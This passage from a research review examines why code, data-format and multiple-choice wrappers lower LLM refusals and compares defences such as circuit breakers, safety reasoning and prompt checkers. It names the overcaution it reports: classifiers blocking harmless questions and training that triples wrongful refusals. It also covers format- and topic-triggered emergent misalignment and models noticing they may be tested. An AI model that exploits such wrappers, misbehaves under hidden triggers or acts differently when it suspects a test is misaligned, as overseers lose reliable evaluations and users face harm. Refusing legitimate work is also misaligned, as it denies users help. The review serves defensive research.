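CodeMimicry's own results on GPT-4o count against non-recognition, because removing the ban on refusing cut the success rate by more than half. If the model had seen nothing harmful in the code, it would have had no reason to refuse, and the ban should have made little difference. The most natural reading is that GPT-4o recognized many of these requests as harmful and that the ban helped to suppress the refusal, though GPT-4o and Llama 3 may not work the same way.

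### From prose to data formats

The "config versus prose" direction from the study of word-matched requests is the difference between the average activations for data formats and for prose. It separates the two kinds of input regardless of how the model responds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for JSON, YAML, TOML and S-expressions grouped together, and the model refused less often as the researchers added more of this direction.

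The direction is also largely orthogonal to the standard refusal directions, so moving a prompt along it barely changes the prompt's position along a refusal direction at the same layer. Something in the later layers must therefore respond to the format and make a refusal less likely.

Prose-bound refusal offers a simple explanation. The later layers might produce a refusal only when one signal indicates that the request is harmful and another indicates that the input looks like an ordinary message. Making the input look like a settings file would weaken the second signal but not the first. Non-recognition fits less well, because under that explanation we would expect the format to affect the safety directions themselves.

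Competition remains a possible explanation, because the direction might represent "this is a record to fill in" as much as "this is not prose", and the two usually occur together. Researchers could separate the two by testing finished records that need no completion, or prose passages that break off mid-sentence.

XML requests offer another test of whether this direction explains why the other formats lower refusal. If it does, XML requests should lie closer to prose along it than JSON requests do. If they lie just as far from prose and the model still refuses them, something important besides this direction affects refusal.

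In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, the instruction to answer with a letter lowered the refusal signal itself to about the level of harmless prompts. The two formats can apparently suppress refusal through different internal mechanisms, though the studies also used different prompts and built their directions differently.

### One refusal direction or several

All these comparisons assume that a refusal direction is a reasonable measure of refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction largely controls refusal, and two 2026 papers tested how far that finding holds.

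*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven kinds of refusal. Some concern harmful requests. In others, the model declines because the request is incomplete, asks for something the model can't do, or treats the model as a person. The researchers computed a direction for each kind and compared them. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, but close to 0 for some pairs. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

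Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect, including more refusals of harmless requests. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. The researchers also split the activations into many smaller features and found that the different kinds of refusal share a core set, while other features are specific to a subject or style.

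Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to switch refusal on and off reliably. For safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one was enough, and adding more helped little. But several different directions worked about equally well. Three mathematical methods each produced a usable direction on Qwen, and two of the three did on Llama.

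They got a very different result when they told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even five directions could not reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect on Llama and damaged Qwen's answers. The directions for safety refusals did not help much either.

Part of this contrast may come from the method. Wang and colleagues found the safety directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the general directions by comparing refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless question. These comparisons could produce different results even if the model handled both kinds of refusal similarly. Still, both papers found that removing a safety direction leaves many other refusals in place.

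The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A single direction can control whether a model refuses harmful requests, even though the activations behind refusal may be more complicated. Misreading the request, an unfamiliar layout, a demand for code and a missing word could all lead to the same low value along this refusal direction. A low value therefore indicates that the model is likely to answer, but doesn't identify which of these causes was responsible.

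Measurements from different studies are also hard to compare. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* took its direction from a general collection of harmful prompts, and Liang and colleagues took theirs from code. Since several directions can control safety refusals equally well, a wrapped request might score low along one and higher along another. Researchers could check this by measuring the same wrapped requests along several directions and confirming that each direction controls refusal in that format.

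### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Refusals learned mostly in prose often fail in code. Betley and colleagues found something like the reverse in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on Python tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and gave no warning. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved harmfully on prompts unrelated to programming, and the effect was most noticeable in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Researchers call this broad change emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

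The behaviour carried over from code to prose only partly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original models were more misaligned when the test questions came in a coding context. The paper's own experiments show this dependence on format much more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, both normally and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

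Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to normal questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the models had to answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25% and 43%. With only 20% insecure code, they were still 22% and 31%. The helpful conversations in the mixture had removed nearly all of the misaligned behaviour from ordinary conversation but left much of it in answers that looked like code.

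This resembles the explanation that accidental cues tie refusal to prose. In these mixtures, all the conversations were good examples and all the code was bad, so format perfectly predicted the assistant's behavior. Format is a weaker predictor in ordinary training, but refusals still appear mostly in chat, and completed programs appear mostly in response to coding prompts. In both cases, a model could learn to base its behavior on format.

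The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. One GPT-4o model, trained with 20% poisoned recipes, gave no misaligned answers to a remark in ordinary English about being bored on a road trip. When the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Behaviour can become tied to whatever distinguishes one group of training examples from another, and code is a very visible distinction.

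GPT-4o without the extra fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers, even when it had to write its answers as Python strings. The format only triggered behaviour that the fine-tuned model had learned from bad examples. Code-wrapper jailbreaks, by contrast, work on models that nobody has trained to misbehave in code, and they usually include a harmful request, a demand to complete something or disguised wording. Competition and missing words may therefore contribute to the jailbreaks but not to the misalignment.

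Emergent misalignment also varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers twelve open models, most of them trained twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B showed the effect consistently. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which appears in many of the refusal experiments, showed no significant effect either time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models. The two newest were the least susceptible, though newer models were not always safer. All eight also became less coherent after fine-tuning, so some of what looks like misalignment may be a loss of ability.

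The format of the training examples may affect how far misalignment spreads. In *model organisms for emergent misalignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor says that training on code and testing in English gave a misalignment rate of roughly 5%, while training and testing on English questions and answers gave stronger effects. The experiments also differed in subject, so the comparison is only suggestive.

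A cleaner test would measure transfer from prose to code and from code to prose in the same model, using a behaviour that safety training had not covered. Researchers could use only prose examples to teach one copy of the model to refuse questions about baking bread, and only code examples to teach another. They would then test both copies in both formats. If each copy refused mainly in the format it was trained on, the result would favour the explanation that refusal is tied to the format in which it was learned. If the copy trained on code also refused in prose, but the copy trained on prose kept completing the code, a tendency to complete code would be the better explanation.

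## What restores refusal across formats, and what it costs

The most direct way to restore refusal is to add wrapped requests paired with refusals to the training data. Liang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B with their own code wrapper, CodeMimicry. They wrapped each of 50 AdvBench requests in ten ways and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 500 prompts, plus 100 samples of harmless code. On 50 other requests, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 62%.

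The improvement is larger than it looks because CodeMimicry gets up to five attempts per request and revises its prompt after each failure. If the attempts were independent, a 90% success rate over five attempts would correspond to about 37% per attempt, and 62% to about 18%. By that rough measure, the training halved the chance that a single attempt works. But most requests still got through, even though the model faced the same wrapper it had trained on, which should have been the easiest case.

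The training set contained only 50 distinct harmful requests, so a larger one might work better. The 210 harmful examples that Chen and colleagues used were enough for multiple-choice questions, but those have a fixed layout, and an attacker can rewrite a program in many ways.

Neither experiment tested a second format, so neither shows whether each format needs its own examples. Yoosuf and colleagues suspect that even combinations of formats and other disguises need their own, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted JSON alone fairly well but not JSON with an encoding and a role-play story added. Pairing eight formats with the 29 older disguises they tried would already give 232 combinations. Still, some refusals carry over without matching examples. Claude refused most requests in Sylph, a language invented for the experiment, and small models that had learned refusals only in prose made fewer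 harmful tool calls. But nobody has trained a model on one wrapper and measured its refusals across many others.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, asked whether a model that complies with an unfamiliar jailbreak lacks the knowledge to refuse or fails to use it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests. Then they sampled many answers to each jailbreak prompt and counted the attack as a success only if every answer was harmful. Usually one harmful answer is enough, but under this stricter rule, sampling more answers lowers the success rate.

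They compared the result with their own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), which trains the model to reason about a request before answering:

| Type of request | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, safest of 64 | SRG, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 58% | 16.5% | 0% |
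| Questions put in the past tense | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Persuasive rewording | 92% | 32% | 44% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the middle column that the model has plenty of knowledge about safety, which refusal training fails to bring out consistently. That reading is reasonable but generous, because a model with only a 5% chance of answering safely per try would give at least one safe answer in 64 about 96% of the time. The classifier that scored the answers could also have counted some off-topic answers as safe. The samples show that the model could produce a safe answer, but not that it understood the danger.

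Adding more standard refusal examples didn't reliably help. When the researchers increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000, attack success fell from 66% to 50% for questions in the past tense but rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for jailbreak templates. They had also added twelve times as many ordinary requests, which may have diluted the refusals.

To make the SRG examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o each harmful request with written guidelines on how to reason about it. GPT-4o had to work step by step, reflect on its reasoning, rate the safety of each step from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on those ratings. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal. Finally, the researchers removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained Llama on the resulting examples, so that it learned to reason this way without being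 given the guidelines.

Reasoning alone helped little against jailbreak templates. In a smaller trial, the attack success rate was 31.5% with plain refusal training and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. Adding reflection and safety ratings reduced it to 11%, and also requiring the model to act on the ratings reduced it to 4.5%. In one published transcript, a model without that last requirement gave its own reasoning the worst safety rating but still provided the harmful answer. Some puzzle transcripts show similar behavior.

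Wang and colleagues didn't test code, data formats or ASCII art. Liang and colleagues tried two other kinds of safety reasoning against CodeMimicry, on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. SafeChain trains a model on safe chains of thought, and SafePath trains it to turn to safety at the very start of its reasoning. They also ran PAIR, which rewords requests in ordinary prose:

| Jailbreak | Original model | SafeChain | SafePath |
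|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMimicry | 92% | 94% | 42% |
| PAIR | 82% | 64% | 8% |

Both methods worked better against prose than against code. SafePath's advantage fits the earlier finding that the first sentence of a chain of thought can determine whether a reasoning model refuses.

OpenAI trained o1 to consult written safety policies as it reasons. Yoosuf and colleagues gave it 159 harmful requests written in a database query language, combined with other disguises, and 46.5% succeeded. They then rewrote the failures in three more formats, one after another, and the total success rate reached 77.9%. Their test doesn't show how o1 would have done without its safety reasoning.

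### Refusing partway through an answer

A model that completes a program may not produce anything harmful until well into its answer, and ordinary refusal training gives it little practice at stopping that late. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, sent 800 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3 70B Instruct. Of the 443 responses that contained a refusal, 441 refused within the first five tokens.

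Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, uses a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. It has two parts. One shows the model the request and an opening piece of the harmful answer, of random length, and trains it to refuse from there. The other goes through the harmful answer token by token and trains the model to write "sorry" next at every point:

loss = −log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of harmful answer) − Σ log P("sorry" | request, first t tokens of harmful answer)

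The sum runs over every position t. If bread were a forbidden subject, the model would learn that "sorry" can follow "Mix", "Mix the" and "Mix the flour" equally well. For a harmful answer of 200 tokens, the first part trains the model to switch to a refusal at one position, and the second part does so at all 200. Neither part rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

The researchers trained Llama 3 70B with each part separately and with both. They tested it on CodeAttack and on prompts without the usual chat layout, which read like text to be continued:

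| Training | CodeAttack | Text to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86% | 95% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 88% | 25% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28% | 5% |
| Both parts | 21.5% | 4% |

Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening helped a lot with plain text but not at all with code. Refusals of code-wrapped requests improved when the model was also trained to predict "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer. The harmful examples alone can't explain this improvement, because preference training on the same harmful and safe answers barely changed CodeAttack's success rate. Few of the refusals came after the model had already given harmful content. When the researchers counted any harmful step before a refusal as a successful attack, the success rate rose only from 21.5% to 22.5%.

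The training questions came from a general collection of harmful questions, not from code wrappers. This is the best evidence that training can restore refusal in code without using code examples, but it covers only one wrapper, and later models' resistance to CodeAttack did not extend to other code jailbreaks. The benefit also varied between models. CodeAttack's success rate fell from 80.5% to 5.5% on Llama 3 70B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training, but only from 67% to 32% on a Mistral model.

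A refusal is no use after a tool call has deleted a file. An output grammar can also prevent the model from writing the word "sorry", so CodeShield trains the model to fall back on harmless code.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the model's activations instead of teaching it a particular reply. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on harmful and harmless text. On harmful text, training pushes the new activations away from the original ones until the two are unrelated. On harmless text, it keeps them as close as possible:

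loss = a × max(0, similarity of new and original activations on harmful text) + b × distance between new and original activations on harmless text

The weights a and b set the balance. After training, the model should no longer be able to continue harmful text sensibly. It may produce nonsense instead of a polite refusal, so a low attack success rate does not necessarily mean a high refusal rate.

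On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut CodeMimicry's success from 90% to 8%, while a related method called Representation Bending cut it to 38%. Liang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that prompts that had previously succeeded now lay closer to the refused ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with prose jailbreaks. Circuit breakers cut the success of persuasive rewording on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 32% to 4%, while SRG cut it to 26%.

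Yoosuf and colleagues were much less favourable, reporting that most existing defences failed. They put 159 HarmBench requests into eight structured forms, some with an added role-play story and encoding. The small Llama models at first gave no harmful answers to the combined disguises, but only because they couldn't decode them. With a simpler encoding, at least one of the eight forms succeeded on 90% or more of the requests. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed, resisted the combined disguises better than the other defences.

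Counting a request as a success if any of the eight forms works explains part of the disagreement about circuit breakers. If each form succeeded on 8% of requests, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.92^8, or about 49%. To reach 90%, each form would need to succeed on about 25%. The scoring can therefore turn a moderate weakness into near-total failure, but it can't turn 8% into 90%, so at least some of these forms must have worked considerably better than CodeMimicry did.

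The wording of the wrappers may explain much of the rest. Much of CodeMimicry's harmful intent sits in English comments. Circuit breakers probably respond mainly to harmful content in ordinary language, so those comments could trigger them more easily than a query that scatters the request across conditions. The two groups also used different requests and judges, and Liang's group counted only answers with the maximum harm score. Running CodeMimicry and the eight forms on the same model, with a separate score for each, would show how much the format matters.

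### Checking prompts and answers

A company can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate tool to screen its prompts or answers. Liang and colleagues tested three such tools against the CodeMimicry attack on eight models. Without them, the attack's success rate averaged 96%. A perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that look unusual, lowered the average to 92.5%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that received both the prompt and the answer, lowered it to 86%. SelfDefend, which asks a second model to look for harmful intent in the prompt, lowered it to 9%.

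GPT-4o had given harmful answers to 90% of these requests, but only 12% got through when SelfDefend also used GPT-4o as the second model to check them. The same model could apparently recognise most of the requests as harmful when asked to judge them, yet it complied when asked to complete the code. This favours competition over non-recognition as an explanation for why code wrappers work. However, there is no figure for how often the checker flagged harmless programs, and a checker that rejected all unfinished code would have let even fewer harmful requests through.

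A disguised request can be easier to detect from the answer than from the prompt. If someone hides "bread" in an anagram, a prompt checker has to solve the anagram to identify the topic, but an answer checker can identify it from the flour, yeast and oven in the recipe, which has to be readable to be useful. The answer also shows how much help the user received. The same question about household chemicals may get one person a safety warning and another person instructions.

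Checking the answer isn't enough if the checker can't read its format. Llama Guard was given the answers and still passed most of them. When Liang and colleagues compared judges on 300 prompts and responses, a version of Llama Guard agreed with human experts 77% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5 Chat. Harmful text is also harder to recognise inside code, so a checker should extract the readable text before it decides. An answer checker can act only after the model has produced some text, so the provider must either hold back the text until the check is complete or stop the model midway. With a tool call, the check has to come before the action.

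OpenAI moved the judgement of answers into training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal training makes the model decide whether to answer based on what the user seems to intend. Even with no wrapper involved, OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off fireworks but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for exactly the same information.

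Safe-completion training gives each final answer a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, then multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the product, its reward, is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore gets no reward for a harmful answer and more for a useful refusal than for a bare one. For borderline requests, it can give general information and leave out the operational detail.

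Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and left safety about the same on openly malicious requests. The remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the boundary between answering and refusing where it is, and makes refusals more explanatory and constructive.

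In principle, a reward based on the answer works for any format, since a harmful program should score 0 however the user asked for it. But the scoring model must recognise harm in code, and training must include enough prompts that lead to harmful code. The experiment reported no separate results for wrapped requests. OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5, but GPT-5 Chat still gave harmful answers to 96% of CodeMimicry's requests within five attempts. OpenAI's separate comparison with o3 used GPT-5 Thinking, a different version that may resist better.

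### Wrongful refusals

Decoupled Refusal Training made Llama 3 70B refuse 64% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, compared with 18.8% after ordinary refusal training. When the researchers added 200 such questions to the training data, the rate fell to 18%, but the average success rate of six jailbreaks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%, still far below the original 70.6%.

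The extra 200 questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the model may have learned to recognize that collection. Its 18% may not hold for other kinds of harmless requests, such as a database query with an alarming column name.

While wrongful refusals more than tripled, the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions only fell from 81.9 to 81.4, because those tests contain almost nothing that an overcautious model would refuse. SRG's coding and tool-use scores have the same limitation, since they don't measure how often the model would refuse legitimate security work. With the larger training set, the 8B model solved 52.4% of one set of programming problems, compared with 53% after ordinary refusal training, and its tool-use score rose from 58.3% to 61.6%. With the smaller set, its tool-use score fell from 54.4%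 to 43.6%.

Liang and colleagues don't report wrongful refusal rates for any of the defences they tested, including the fine-tuning with 100 samples of harmless code. The 8% for circuit breakers and the 9% for SelfDefend therefore can't be weighed against wrongful refusals. None of these experiments measured wrongful refusals of harmless JSON or SQL tasks either. A fair test would put harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper. If a model refuses both the malicious program and a bread recipe written as a program, it has learned to refuse based on the format.

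When nearly all requests are harmless, a checker with a small error rate can still flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 coding requests are harmful, and a checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will stop 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven out of twelve flags will be mistakes.

Recent models show this trade-off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Fable 5, which has additional classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, at first blocked the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic later cut the model's biology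 blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

The classifiers for Fable 5.1 still stopped some harmless requests, which Anthropic's system card describes as a deliberate safety margin around the model's stronger cybersecurity abilities. With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The figures count all blocks, justified or not, so they don't give the rate of wrongful blocks.

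A mistaken block is also less of a problem with Fable, because an older Claude model answers when a classifier stops a request. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers biology requests. A programmer whose harmless question is blocked still gets a reply from a weaker model, which is usually better than no reply.

### What is known about current models

Companies' system cards usually report jailbreak resistance as a combined score, which can hide a large gap between formats, such as the one between JSON and SQL on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives a combined score for a test that inserts known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and grades the answers. OpenAI had removed the examples that all its models consistently handled safely, because they no longer distinguished between models. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor and GPT-5.2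 Instant did worse, although some of the apparent failures were grading errors.

Jailbreak resistance hasn't improved steadily in later models. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra credits new training methods with making it significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both 6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their jailbreak resistance regressed. The adjustment partly offset the regression.

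*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes some slippage in Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's measures of harmlessness, though most scores remained very high. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards around Fable. A test through Fable would therefore measure the model and its classifiers together, and researchers would have to separate the two to find out whether the model itself refuses wrapped requests.

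The published experiments on code wrappers, data formats, word puzzles and ASCII art did not test Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. The evidence for the repairs is even older. Researchers tested SRG, Decoupled Refusal Training and circuit breakers mainly on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models, and they tested the checks on models no newer than GPT-5 Chat. The red-team study of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 found low success rates for automated jailbreaks in general, which is encouraging, but it gave no separate rate for jailbreaks that change a request's format.

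New tests will also be harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security, the 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A harmful request inside a strange puzzle looks a lot like a test, so a model might refuse it and still comply with a similar request in an ordinary-looking code file.
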